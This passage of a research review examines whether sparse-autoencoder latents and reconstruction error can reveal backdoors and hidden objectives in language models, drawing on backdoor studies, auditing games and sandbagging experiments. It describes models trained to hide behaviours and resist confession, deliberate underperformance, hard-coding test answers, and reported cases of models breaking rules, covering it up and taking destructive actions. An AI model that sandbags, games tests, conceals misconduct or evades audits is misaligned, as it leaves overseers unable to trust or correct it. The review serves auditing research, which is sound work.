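
Fine-tuning can therefore leave information in the part of an activation that a dictionary misses. Someone who removes unwanted behaviour by editing latents could leave that information in place. This is some reason to monitor the error, but recognising a document is very different from detecting a hidden objective. Differences in vector length did not explain the result, so an alarm that measured only the error's length would probably miss most of this evidence. The researchers found the evidence by training detectors on documents whose status they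 knew, and an auditor who suspects an unknown backdoor has no such examples.

### Backdoors among ordinary latents

There is also good evidence that backdoors show up in the part an ordinary SAE captures. In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) studied six kinds of backdoor in six models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. Among other things, the triggers made the models answer harmful requests, refuse harmless ones, give dangerous advice to people in certain countries or misjudge the sentiment of a text. They used public SAEs that had not been trained on the backdoored models.

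The researchers gave the same triggered prompts to a model with the backdoor and to its clean original, and measured the average change in each latent:

$$\Delta_i = \mathbb{E}_x\big[z_i^{\text{backdoored}}(x) - z_i^{\text{clean}}(x)\big]$$

In Qwen3 8B, five latents were among the ten that changed most for more than one of the three backdoors. This much overlap would almost never happen by chance in a dictionary of about 65,000 latents.

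These latents also affected backdoors that the researchers had not used to find them. Suppressing one latent reduced the success of the sentiment backdoor by 96%, and suppressing another completely stopped the backdoor that caused refusals. Suppression was less effective against a sentiment backdoor that the researchers inserted by editing the model's weights directly, reducing its success by at most 42%.

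The best single latent separated triggered from clean prompts with an AUROC of 0.78 to 0.87 in five of the models and 0.70 in the sixth. Mahmoud and colleagues also trained a classifier on ten latents using only the backdoor for harmful requests. They applied it unchanged to the other backdoors, where its AUROC ranged from 0.60 to 0.81. The classifier is the fairer guide to what an auditor could achieve, because picking the best of several detectors inflates the result.

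An SAE trained without exposure to the backdoor still captured enough of it to detect it fairly well and often to stop it. This suggests that a backdoor need not lie entirely in the reconstruction error. The error may also contain evidence of the backdoor, but the comparison covered only latents, whole activations and weights, not the error on its own.

Mahmoud and colleagues think the latents represent a switch from one mode of behaviour to another, but say their precise meaning is still unclear. An auditor's dictionary could therefore contain such a latent without a label. If so, an alarm based on missing labels might flag a backdoor that left the reconstruction error normal. The experiment did not test whether latents without clear labels were more likely than others to be involved in the backdoor.

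### Harmless fine-tuning changes the model too

A planted behaviour is useful evidence only if harmless training doesn't affect the unexplained part in the same way. In *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters*, Prasanth K (2026) trained adapters for Gemma 2 9B on 10,000 ordinary instructions and passed the resulting change in the model's activations through a public SAE for the original model. The error was 1.1 to 2.5 times as long as the change itself, whereas an SAE that output only zeros would have scored 1. New SAEs trained on these changes had errors of 0.34 to 0.65, so the changes did have structure that an SAE could learn.

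The test put the public SAE at a disadvantage because it had been trained to rebuild whole activations, not the differences between them. Prasanth K also reports that the new latents pointed in very different directions from the old ones, with an average similarity of 0.07 between a new latent and its closest match. Random directions would give almost the same result, since the best of 16,384 random matches in a space of this size has a similarity of about 0.067. The low similarity could therefore mean that the adapters use new directions, or that many of the new latents stayed close to their random starting values.

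Other work suggests that fine-tuning mostly uses existing features in new ways. *Feature Drift* (Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues) offers this as the reason an SAE for a base model still works on the chat version. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (Chopra, 2026) found that fine-tuning hardly changed the overall direction of a model's activations but greatly changed which latents were active.

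These findings are compatible. If a change makes up 1% of an activation's variance, the SAE's FVU will rise by only about 0.01 even if the SAE misses the change completely, but the change can still push some latents above their thresholds and others below. An auditor who compares a model with its earlier version should therefore expect many differences even after harmless training, and activity that the earlier version's SAE can't explain is not a sign of a planted objective.

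### Narrow fine-tuning as a test case

Most of these experiments planted one unusual behaviour with a small, specialised set of examples. Minder, Dumas and colleagues found in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) that such training leaves unusually obvious marks. They examined 33 model organisms, including models trained on false facts, risky financial advice or a love of cats. For each, they averaged the difference between the fine-tuned and original models' activations over the first five tokens of 10,000 random web texts.

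The difference was related to the planted behaviour, even though the texts were not. When the researchers added this difference to the model's activations, the cat-loving model put cats into a joke about a barista and a physicist. They gave such results to an AI agent, which identified the general subject of the fine-tuning for 91% of the organisms after at most five exchanges with the models. An agent without the results did so for only 39%, even with fifty exchanges.

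Minder and colleagues think the cause is overfitting. If every training example is about cake, the model can reduce its loss by representing cake all the time. To test this, they removed the difference from three fine-tuned models. Predictions got worse on the fine-tuning data but better on ordinary web text in two of the three.

Mixing ordinary text into the training data removed most of the trace. When half the data was ordinary text, the agents could no longer reliably identify even the general subject. In one small model, the mixing also weakened the false belief, so the trace was weaker partly because the model had learned less. Broad fine-tuning of the kind that turns a base model into a chat assistant left little or no trace.

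Experiments with adapters can show that a behaviour can appear in a model's remainder or in its latents, and that changing those components affects it. They can also expose a weak method, because a method that misses an obvious planted behaviour is unlikely to find a subtle one. But success on a narrow adapter is weak evidence that a method would find a flaw that develops over a long and varied training run. Such a flaw might share its features with useful skills, and there may be no clean earlier version of the model to compare with. The proportion of planted behaviours found in the remainder therefore cannot be used to estimate the proportion of natural flaws that would be found there.

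### A backdoor from pretraining

A more realistic test is to plant the behaviour during pretraining, among billions of words of other text. The developers of Gaperon, a family of English and French models, did this with a harmless backdoor. A three-word Latin phrase makes the models continue an English text in French, and another makes them continue in German. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on these models and looked for latents that fired on the triggers but not on ordinary text or requests for translation.

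Some SAE latents detected the triggers very well, as measured by F1, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. In a middle layer of the eight-billion-parameter model, the best latent for the French trigger scored 0.946 when about 0.02% of the SAE's training examples contained triggers, and 1.000 when 1% did. The median score rose much more, from 0.32 to 1.00. An SAE whose training data rarely contains a trigger can still learn to recognise it, but much less reliably. This fits the tendency of dictionaries to leave out rare features, and it is a problem for an auditor whose training text may not contain the trigger at all.

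A latent can recognise a trigger without controlling the behaviour that follows. Many latents in the model's attention and feed-forward layers fired reliably on the trigger, but switching them off rarely stopped the change of language. Switching off latents in the residual stream was more effective. For French, switching off the best set reduced the share of texts that changed language by 79 percentage points. For German, with the SAE trained on the ordinary mixture, some latents recognised the trigger just as well, but switching them off made almost no difference.

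The French result also shows that the SAE had captured most of what this backdoor relies on. Antoun and colleagues replaced the model's activation with the SAE's reconstruction before they removed any latents, which discarded the reconstruction error. Removing latents then lowered the rate by 79 points, so the model must still have switched language in at least 79% of cases with that error already gone. The backdoor also works through the components the model normally uses for French, so most of the behaviour is ordinary French-language activity, triggered in an unusual way.

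This doesn't settle how often a backdoor depends on the error. Antoun and colleagues counted a removal test only if the reconstruction alone still produced the target language at least half of the time. This was reasonable, because otherwise they could not tell what removing the latents had achieved. But the rule excludes backdoors that stop working without the error, which are the kind that an alarm based on reconstruction error would need to catch.

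## What auditing games show about finding planted objectives

In an auditing game, one group plants a behaviour in a model, and investigators who don't know what it is try to discover it. This removes the advantage researchers have when they planted the behaviour themselves and already know what to look for.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the first blinded game with a language model, in March 2025, three of four teams discovered a hidden objective that the model's training had taught it to conceal. The objective was reward hacking, which means getting high scores from whatever grades the model instead of doing what people want. The teams used SAEs among other techniques. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that they identified the objective by inspecting which features were active, so the useful evidence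 came from features whose meaning they could read.

The game included no harmless models, so it couldn't show how often the same methods would lead a team to conclude that a harmless model had a hidden objective. It was also hard to repeat, because people who have learned the answer can't play again. Later researchers dealt with these problems separately, the first by adding harmless decoys and the second by replacing the human teams with an AI agent.

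### AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models with hidden behaviours, all based on Llama 3.3 70B. The 14 behaviours include flattering users, favouring Russia's geopolitical interests, and giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. They planted each behaviour in two ways, then made two versions of each resulting model, using a different method for each to train it not to confess. This gives 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

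Sheshadri and colleagues planted behaviours by training models either on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, or on 40,000 synthetic documents describing fictional tests in which the model had shown it. Many of the models then revealed their behaviour when asked, so the researchers collected these answers and had another model rewrite them to reveal nothing. They trained half of the models only to imitate the rewritten answers. They trained the other half with a method called KTO, which also used the original answers as examples of what not to say. KTO made the models reveal their behaviour less often.

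The investigator was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could write up to 25,000 tokens during an investigation and then submitted up to ten guesses. A run succeeded if any guess matched the planted behaviour. The agent investigated every model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools, so the overall success rate for each set comes from 896 runs.

With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. Some behaviours were easy to see. For example, the agent found a strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs. Such a behaviour is hidden only in that the model won't admit to it. The table shows how some of the added tools changed the success rate.

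| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with generated prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's message, with generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Starting the model's answer for it, with generated prompts | 51.6% |
| Reports from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

In text completion, the model continues raw text outside the chat format. The three best tools use another language model to write up to 100 varied prompts at a time. When the agent had to write the prompts itself, the three techniques did no better than chat.

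SAEs gave little benefit on any of the four kinds of model. Tools that read or change a model's activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and received the weaker training against confession, but lowered it by between three and four percentage points on the KTO models.

The 58% success rate depends heavily on how the researchers planted the behaviours. Text completion succeeded in more than 80% of runs on models trained on documents, probably because continuing a text leads these models to produce the kind of document they were trained on. There were equal numbers of models trained on documents and on conversations, so the success rate on the latter must have been only about 31%. For the hardest group, models trained on conversations and then with KTO, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. An auditor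 looking for a flaw that nobody planted doesn't know which group her model resembles.

### How the SAE tool treats unexplained activity

The SAE tool in AuditBench discards most of the evidence that an alarm based on unexplained components would use. It runs the model on 50 fixed prompts, most of which ask about secrets or hidden goals, and records the 50 strongest latents at each token. It uses a public SAE for the original Llama model, with existing labels. A language model then removes latents that concern only grammar or formatting, and those with no meaningful description.

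Next, a language model scores, from 0 to 1, whether the remaining latents at each token share a theme. The tool drops tokens that score below 0.4 because, as Sheshadri and colleagues explain, incoherent positions "likely reflect noise". The agent doesn't see the reconstruction error either.

Suppose a planted behaviour activates six unlabelled latents at one token, and three labelled ones, for sailing, tax law and birthdays. Someone who treats unexplained latents as a warning would want to look at that token first. The tool in AuditBench would delete the six unlabelled latents, find no common theme among the other three, and drop the token.

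Sheshadri and colleagues had a practical reason for this design. They tried different thresholds on twelve of the models, and 0.4 produced the most useful evidence, while lower thresholds let through too much noise. But they counted an output as useful only if it would point an investigator towards the particular behaviour, which a latent without a description can hardly do. An alarm only has to show that something is wrong. To find out whether incoherent activity could serve as an alarm, someone would have to compare how common it is in altered and unaltered models, and they didn't make that comparison.

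### Showing evidence and using it

The best result for SAEs came from a model that was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific legislation. It had learned this from documents and had received the weaker training against confession. The agent identified the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with the SAE tool. The tool showed latents related to AI governance, regulation and criticism of government, which led the agent to ask about AI policy. After more questions, it found that the model opposed regulation of AI but not of other things.

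A difference as large as 1 against 8 would arise by chance in fewer than 2% of comparisons. But Sheshadri and colleagues chose to highlight this case from many comparisons, and the model was one of the twelve they had used to tune the tool. Other tools did better on the same model. An activation oracle, which is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, raised the number of successes to 14, and two of the tools with generated prompts raised it to 15.

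The latents helped here because their labels named a subject. If the tool had shown only that something unfamiliar was active, the agent would still have had to guess that the subject was regulation.

In another case, the labels were relevant but the agent didn't understand what they meant. The model had learned to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing code that just returned the tests' expected answers. The SAE tool found latents such as one for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. This was close to the planted behaviour, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding instead of checking whether the model was writing code to fit the tests.

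Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. Recognising evidence for a known behaviour is easier than working out the behaviour from the evidence. The problem isn't specific to SAEs. Petri's reports on one model plainly described how it became increasingly enthusiastic during a conversation, but the agent mistook this for flattery. Agents also neglected useful tools, and never used basic text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it.

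The gap would probably be wider for an alarm based on unlabelled latents, since the agent would have even less information. Such an alarm could still help by showing which prompts deserve more attention. An investigator could then vary those prompts and watch how the model's answers change. But this requires a prompt that triggers the relevant activity. No activation-based tool helped with the model that praised only Anthropic researchers, possibly because the fixed prompts never mentioned such researchers.

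Misleading evidence can also make an investigation worse. When Sheshadri and colleagues steered models towards honesty, the models often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the investigating agent wasted time following up these confessions. Agents that read Petri's reports questioned the model only about a third as often as agents with chat alone. A warning that often gave false alarms could distract investigators in the same way.

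AuditBench can't measure how often this would happen, because every model in the game has a planted behaviour and the agent's instructions say so. But an error in its training data shows how a false alarm could happen. About 11% of the examples used to train the first KTO models had a user's message in place of the desired answer, so the models sometimes continued past the end of their answer and invented a reply from the user. Sheshadri and colleagues corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated the experiments. If they had missed the error, an alarm for unusual activity might have reacted to it, and an auditor could have mistaken this for a sign of the planted behaviour.

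Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that agents did better in a similar game with a newer tool, which describes activations in ordinary text, than with other methods. Anthropic's *natural language autoencoders* describes the target, a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motivation behind dozens of odd habits, such as adding chocolate to every recipe. Agents with the tool could succeed even without access to the target's training data, but they usually failed. Dubach (2026), in *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, puts their success rate at 12–15%, four to five times that of the baselines. As with the SAE tool in AuditBench, the agents worked from readable descriptions.

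### A game with harmless decoys

In December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a study of an auditing game that included harmless models. Sandbagging is when a model conceals what it can do. If a model sandbags on tests for dangerous abilities, its developer may release it with too few safeguards.

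One team prepared five models. Two had learned to sandbag, which means they deliberately underperformed on some tests, unless the prompt contained a password. The password let the team confirm that these models still had the ability. The other three models were harmless, but two had odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, meant to confuse the investigators. One of the sandbagging models also had such a habit, so an odd habit did not show whether a model was sandbagging.

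A second team of three or four people had to decide which models were sandbagging and on which tests. They had 160 person-hours for the first phase, in which they could read the models' answers, try different prompts and use probes on the activations. In the second phase, they had another 80 hours and could also retrain the models. They could compare each model with Llama 3.1 8B, a small model they knew to be harmless. To win, they had to give each sandbagging model a probability of at least 90% and each harmless one at most 50%, and support their accusations with clear evidence.

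| Model | What it was | Probability of sandbagging, first phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baobab | Harmless | 92% | 92% |
| Cedar | Sandbagging on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Maple | Harmless | 91% | 49% |
| Oak | Sandbagging on one test | 93% | 49% |
| Yew | Harmless | 95% | 95% |

The investigators classified one of the five models correctly in the first phase and two in the second. Someone who accused all five would also have got two right. Taylor and colleagues note that the investigators probably exaggerated their probabilities because of the rules for winning, but the investigators were just as mistaken in their written report, where they stated that Cedar was the only model that should be deployed.

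The investigators relied mainly on the models' answers and on how much each model improved with different prompts, and both kinds of evidence misled them. Cedar's mistakes looked like those of a genuinely weaker model, while the harmless models seemed to behave strangely. A program that analysed the answers flagged Baobab as strongly suspicious, partly because the model's score of 49.9% on one test was so close to 50%, which the program treated as a possible sign of deliberately aiming for the middle.

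Yew is the clearest example of a false alarm. It was a copy of the small model that the investigators already knew to be harmless, with extra layers that only made it look larger. They became suspicious when it repeated commands that had already failed, because they expected better from a model of its apparent size. In effect, they treated behaviour they couldn't explain as a warning sign, so they accused a model they had been told to trust. They made no such mistake in an earlier practice game, where the harmless models showed no odd behaviour.

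Even the one correct answer in the first phase was partly luck. Oak was sandbagging only on a computer-security test. The investigators gave that a 75% probability, but they gave a 92% probability to sandbagging on a general reasoning test.

Probes did better than the other methods in the first phase, giving Cedar raised scores for deception across many tests. But double negatives also raised the scores, and investigators again had useful evidence that they didn't trust enough to change their conclusion.

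Retraining gave the best results. The investigators trained a model on a single correct answer to a test question and measured how much its score rose. Cedar improved so much that they raised its probability to 96%. But harmless models sometimes improved too. Baobab's score on one test rose by ten percentage points, so the investigators continued to suspect it. They had no time to retrain Yew or to try the method on Oak's security test, and they wrongly lowered Oak's probability to 49%. When Taylor and colleagues tried the method on that test after the game, Oak's score rose by about 35 points.

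### Sparse autoencoders after the sandbagging game

The investigators didn't use SAEs during the game, because training one for each model would have taken too long. Taylor and colleagues tried them afterwards, when everyone knew which models were sandbagging. They used the same public SAE as AuditBench, and only on Cedar and Oak, because both came from Llama 3.3 70B.

During the tests, the most active latents in Cedar and Oak included some labelled as relating to programming errors, hedging and refusal. In the original Llama model, more of the most active latents had labels related to the task itself, such as step-by-step mathematical reasoning. This difference is consistent with Cedar and Oak representing their own mistakes in some way, but it is weak evidence, because a model that makes more mistakes for innocent reasons might well activate the same latents.

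Taylor and colleagues also examined a latent labelled "The assistant acknowledging potential for incorrect information". On Cedar, it was more active during the tests than in ordinary conversation, and the difference was larger than in the original model. But it was not among the top latents, so the investigators might not have noticed it. In ordinary conversation, it was less active on Cedar than on the original model, and the increase on tests stood out only after Taylor and colleagues corrected for this. The investigators couldn't have compared the two models themselves, because the rules didn't give them the original. The latent's activity was also only weakly related to how much Cedar was underperforming on each test.

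The original Llama model, which nobody had trained to sandbag, had a latent with an even more suspicious label. Its most active latent during the tests was labelled as explaining why the assistant can't fulfil an unethical request, although the model wasn't openly refusing anything. This latent wasn't in the top 20 in ordinary conversation, so an investigator could easily have concluded that the model was holding back during the tests.

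Taylor and colleagues remained divided on how much SAEs would have helped the investigators. In an informal post about the game, Taylor and Bloom describe the SAE work as fairly quick and say it may have left too much room for personal interpretation, though they think further study could show more clearly that SAEs are useful. The AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* is more positive, calling probes and SAEs useful for identifying sandbagging but fragile and easily confused. The more cautious view of SAEs is better supported, because the only tests were unblinded and included none of the three harmless models.

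All of this work used labelled latents. Nobody checked whether Cedar and Oak had larger reconstruction errors or more active unlabelled latents than the original model. The institute has published the models and the SAE is public, so other researchers could still run this check.

### How the planting affects the result

Investigators' success also depends on how the behaviour got into the model. Szablewski and colleagues trained 61 small models with three harmless behaviours: believing false facts about cake baking, preferring Italian food, and bringing up submarines in military discussions. They used seven training methods and adjusted them so that models with the same behaviour showed it about equally often. This matters because a behaviour that appears more often is easier to find with any tool.

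The tools still succeeded far more often on some models than on others. Szablewski and colleagues trained some models by mixing the behaviour into the developer's own final stage of training, which is closer to how a model might pick up a flaw by accident. The behaviour was often harder to find in these models than in those given ordinary fine-tuning. They made another 96 models by training a clean model on the answers of one that already showed the behaviour, and in most of these it was much harder still to find. They also tested SAEs, but found "little valid signal" and left them out of the main results.

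*How to train your model organism* (2026) reports that, in models that answer medical questions, measures of a planted flaw's realism were correlated with how well auditing methods worked, though the study doesn't show that realism was the cause. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) says it is unclear whether a tool that helps investigators find planted behaviours would help as much with behaviours that arise naturally.

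Taylor and Bloom say that realism could also make the task easier. Their sandbagging models were trained directly to underperform and may not have represented themselves as doing so. A model that had to reason about when to hide its abilities might leave clearer evidence in its activations and written reasoning. The results of these games therefore can't be treated as either a best or a worst case.

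### What developers report before release

Some system cards, the reports in which developers describe how they tested a new model, now include interpretability evidence. Anthropic's April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview has a section on the model's internals. *White-Box Interpretability*, an independent summary, lists some of the SAE latents that Anthropic used, with labels such as "strategic manipulation", "avoiding suspicion" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". Earlier versions of the model sometimes broke rules and covered it up, and latents for concealment were active when they did so. Anthropic's reason for limiting access to the model was its cybersecurity abilities, according to *Overview*, another page from the same summary.

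In the June card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic used interpretability to examine cases where the model took reckless or destructive actions to finish a user's task. The analysis indicated that the model was aware at the time that these actions were transgressive. This is an example of what Nanda's team calls narrow incrimination.

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) puts its analysis of internals in a section on how far the alignment assessment can be trusted. In the summary, Anthropic rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", up from "very low". It attributes the increase to recent incidents in cybersecurity tests, not to anything unexplained inside the model.

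In these examples, the interpretability evidence concerns named concepts, and Anthropic doesn't make the amount of unexplained activity a condition for release. The examples all come from one developer, so other developers may set such a condition. But they show that a developer with a large interpretability team uses SAEs mainly to look for things it can name.

### The missing game

No published auditing game seems to have tested whether the unexplained part of a model can warn of hidden behaviour. Wu and Che come closest. In their second dictionary, a latent for the planted objective ranked first every time, but they had planted the objectives themselves and knew which prompts would elicit them.

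A proper test would show investigators only some measure of the unexplained part, such as the reconstruction error or the activity of unlabelled latents, and ask them which models contain a hidden behaviour. It would also need many harmless models. A random guess picks out both flawed models in a set of five one time in ten, but it picks out all ten flawed models in a set of twenty only one time in 184,756.

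AuditBench provides 56 flawed models. Researchers could train a similar number of harmless ones with the same methods and amounts of data, so that investigators couldn't succeed just by noticing that a model had received extra training. One group of investigators could then work with only the labelled latents, and another with the unlabelled latents and reconstruction error as well. If the second group found more of the planted behaviours without accusing more of the harmless models, the unexplained part would have given them information the labelled latents did not.

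## How often the alarm would be wrong

An alarm can be wrong by flagging a harmless model or by missing one with a hidden behaviour. Its sensitivity is the share of models with a hidden behaviour that it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of harmless models that it flags. Nobody seems to have published either rate for an alarm based on unexplained components, so any estimate has to use assumed rates, which are only illustrative.

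### Counting components

Suppose that 10% of the auditor's 65,536 latents lack a good description and that five latents serve a hidden behaviour. She then has about 6,550 latents to investigate. Even if all five are among them, only about 1 in 1,300 serves the hidden behaviour. At ten minutes per latent, investigating them all would take almost 1,100 hours. If she examined 100 at random, she would have about a 7% chance of finding any of the five.

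Assuming that all five harmful latents lack a description makes the alarm look more useful than it may be. If harmful latents get good descriptions as often as other latents do, she should expect only 0.5 of the five to be among her 6,550, and a missing description would not make a latent any more likely to be harmful.

Real counts are just as large. The dictionaries that Wu and Che trained on the remainders of the unmodified Mistral and Qwen used 2,939 and 6,723 of their 8,192 latents (36% and 82%). Five extra latents for a hidden behaviour would have changed either total by less than 0.2%, while the two ordinary models differed by 3,784. An alarm with a threshold of 5,000 latents would have flagged Qwen but not Mistral. Part of the difference may come from the training data, since the Qwen dictionary was trained on 2 million different activations and the Mistral one on 870,000, repeated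 six times.

Wu and Che write that evidence from outside the reference panel is "not automatically unsafe" but deserves high priority for review. An ordinary model has thousands of such latents, so an auditor still needs a way to decide which to review first.

### From components to whole models

Now suppose that 1 model in 100 hides something, and that an alarm for whole models has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. All three numbers are assumptions. Out of 10,000 models, 100 hide something and 90 of those set off the alarm. Of the 9,900 harmless models, 495 set it off too, so only 90 of the 585 alarms are correct. If $H$ means that a model hides something and $A$ that the alarm goes off, Bayes' rule gives the same result:

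$$P(H \mid A) = \frac{0.01 \times 0.9}{0.01 \times 0.9 + 0.99 \times 0.05} \approx 0.15$$

With a false-alarm rate of 0.5%, about 64.5% of alarms would be correct. Catching every flawed model while leaving the false-alarm rate at 5% would help much less, since only 17% of alarms would then be correct.

The result also depends on how common hidden behaviour is, which nobody knows. The table shows the chance that a flagged model has hidden behaviour, with the sensitivity still at 90%.

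| Models that hide something (assumed) | False-alarm rate of 5% | False-alarm rate of 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 67% | 95% |
| 1 in 100 | 15% | 64.5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2% | 15% |

A silent alarm lowers the chance that a model is hiding something, but by how much depends almost entirely on the alarm's sensitivity. If 1 model in 100 is hiding something, the false-alarm rate is 5%, and the alarm catches about 90% of these models, silence lowers the chance from 1% to about 0.1%. If the alarm catches only 20% of them, silence lowers the chance to about 0.8%.

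Researchers usually report an AUROC instead of these two rates. If we assume that the scores of good and bad cases follow bell curves of equal width, catching 90% of the bad cases with a 5% false-alarm rate requires an AUROC of about 0.98, and lowering that rate to 0.5% requires about 0.997. The detector Johnston and colleagues used to count unfamiliar latents had an average AUROC of 0.74 on Llama. At that level, catching 90% of the bad cases would mean flagging about 65% of the good ones.

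The experiment tested single inputs, not whole models. The detector's scores also varied widely around the average, and were above 0.99 on addition and multiplication. An alarm's error rate could therefore be very low for one kind of hidden behaviour and too high to be useful for another.

### Why nobody has measured the rates

To measure the alarm's sensitivity, researchers need many models with known hidden behaviours, and they must fix the threshold before seeing the results. Model organisms could supply the behaviours, but experiments so far have mostly ranked latents or prompts without setting a threshold for a whole model. Taylor and colleagues say the ten models in their two sandbagging games, investigated by a single team, are too few to estimate detection rates. They also cite evidence that training can make a model's internals look ordinary to a detector, so sensitivity measured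 on models without such training may be too high.

Measuring the false-alarm rate requires many harmless models. The closest to a suitable collection comes from TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme on backdoors, which it calls trojans. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes 19,264 models that the programme's testers trained, about half of them with a backdoor. Outside teams then built detectors to identify which models had one.

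False positives were "a major issue" throughout the programme. Some detectors reacted to a model's ordinary mistakes, so the testers tried to make every model as accurate as possible. Harmless models had learned shortcuts from their data, such as associating cows with grassy backgrounds. An attacker could exploit such a shortcut much like a planted trigger, and detectors often confused the two. An alarm based on unexplained components could have the same problem, because an unusual shortcut may also look unusual inside the model.

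The programme's results don't apply directly to unexplained components in language models. Most of the models were fairly small and did tasks such as classifying images or judging the sentiment of a text. The three rounds on large language models had 194 models in total. The most successful detectors examined a model's weights or tried to reconstruct its trigger, and did not use unexplained components.

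TrojAI also shows how much sensitivity can depend on the planted behaviour. In one language-model round, four teams had detectors with a perfect AUROC. When the testers tried these detectors on 12 models whose triggers worked less reliably, the results varied widely, and the worst was close to guessing. In an earlier round on question answering, a similar change lowered the median AUROC by less than 0.05. A developer who measures an alarm's sensitivity on one set of model organisms therefore can't assume it will be the same on another.

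### What a calibration set would need

A calibration set is a collection of ordinary cases used to choose a threshold. *IdeaLens* (2026), a paper on detecting AI-generated ideas in writing, gives a useful rule for how large the set should be. It calibrated its detector on 80,000 human documents and accepted a threshold only if at least 25 false positives were expected above it. With fewer, a handful of unusual documents could determine the threshold.

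By the same rule, a false-alarm rate of 5% requires 500 ordinary models, and a rate of 0.5% requires 5,000. If half of TrojAI's 194 language models were harmless, those 97 would support a false-alarm rate no lower than about 26%.

Checking an already fixed threshold takes fewer models. If the alarm stays silent on 59 ordinary models, an auditor can be 95% confident that its false-alarm rate is below 5%. To be equally confident that the rate is below 0.5%, she needs 598 models with no alarms. Wu and Che trained each ordinary SAE in their comparison on 400 million tokens. At that rate, training one SAE for each of 500 models would take 200 billion tokens. She could use one SAE for many models fine-tuned from the same original, which would take much less compute. But such models resemble one another, so tests on 500 versions of Llama would be weak evidence of how the alarm behaves on Qwen.

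The variety of the harmless text used for comparison matters as much as the amount. In the sandbagging game, the investigators compared each model's deception scores with its scores on a small set of harmless conversations. Maple, a harmless model, scored higher than it did on those conversations, which made the investigators more suspicious of it. Taylor and colleagues later found that the difference disappeared with a larger and more diverse set. *IdeaLens* similarly warns that a threshold may not keep its false-positive rate on unfamiliar kinds of text, so it measures the rate again in every evaluation.

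The ordinary models should therefore include some with odd but harmless habits, some trained for other languages or for code, and some fine-tuned harmlessly several times. The auditor has to treat them exactly like the suspect model, with the same dictionary size, test text and standard for an explained latent. She also needs to set some aside for a final check, because TrojAI's detectors often fitted the peculiarities of the models their developers had tuned them on.

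No one can be certain that the models in the calibration set are harmless. A few flawed ones among 500 would move the threshold only slightly, but a flaw that most of the models shared would count as normal, as it would in a reference panel.

### Comparing with an earlier version

A developer can reduce the number of false alarms by ignoring everything that was already in the model before fine-tuning. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, adapt the crosscoder for this. They reserve 80% of its dictionary for latents that can differ between the two versions, and train those latents to predict the change in activations. If $\Delta$ is the fine-tuned model's activation minus the original's, $z_\Delta$ holds the strengths of the reserved latents, and $W_{ft}$ and $W_{base}$ are their directions in the two models, training adds the penalty

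$$\big\|\Delta - (W_{ft} - W_{base})\,z_\Delta\big\|^2$$

Kassem and colleagues tested the method on ten model organisms and examined the three latents that differed most between the two versions. In all ten cases, strengthening or weakening at least one of the three affected the planted behaviour. Usually only the top-ranked latent had this effect, so up to two of the three were false alarms. An auditor can still check three latents easily, whereas checking 6,550 would take her months.

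They also ran the method on two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B, to see whether it would find differences that weren't there. For each latent they compared the lengths of its directions in the two models, using a ratio that is 0.5 when the lengths are equal. Every ratio was between 0.492 and 0.506, so no latent stood out. This is a sensible check, but identical copies are the easiest case. A harder test is to compare a model with a harmlessly fine-tuned copy, because harmless fine-tuning also changes activations.

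Kassem and colleagues report a "method-level" false-positive rate of 0%, but they count a false positive when a method fails to find any latent that controls the planted behaviour, which most people would call a miss. The figure therefore measures the method's sensitivity on ten models. The method's false-alarm rate after harmless fine-tuning is still unknown.

Evidence from ordinary chat training suggests that false alarms could be common for some designs. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) examines latents that seemed to exist only in the chat version of a model. In a crosscoder that penalised the summed strength of its latents, artefacts of the crosscoder's training affected most of these latents. For example, the penalty can shrink a latent's direction in the original model to zero even though the original model uses the same feature.

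The method of Kassem and colleagues requires about 200 million tokens of training for each comparison and access to the earlier version of the model. It also cannot detect anything the earlier version already contained, such as a backdoor from pretraining.

### Counting only what affects behaviour

The auditor could also set the alarm to ignore unexplained latents that don't affect the model's output. To find them, she can switch off each latent in turn and see what changes. With 6,550 latents and 200 prompts, that would take about 1.3 million runs of the model. Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate the effects of many such changes at once, which takes less compute but is less accurate.

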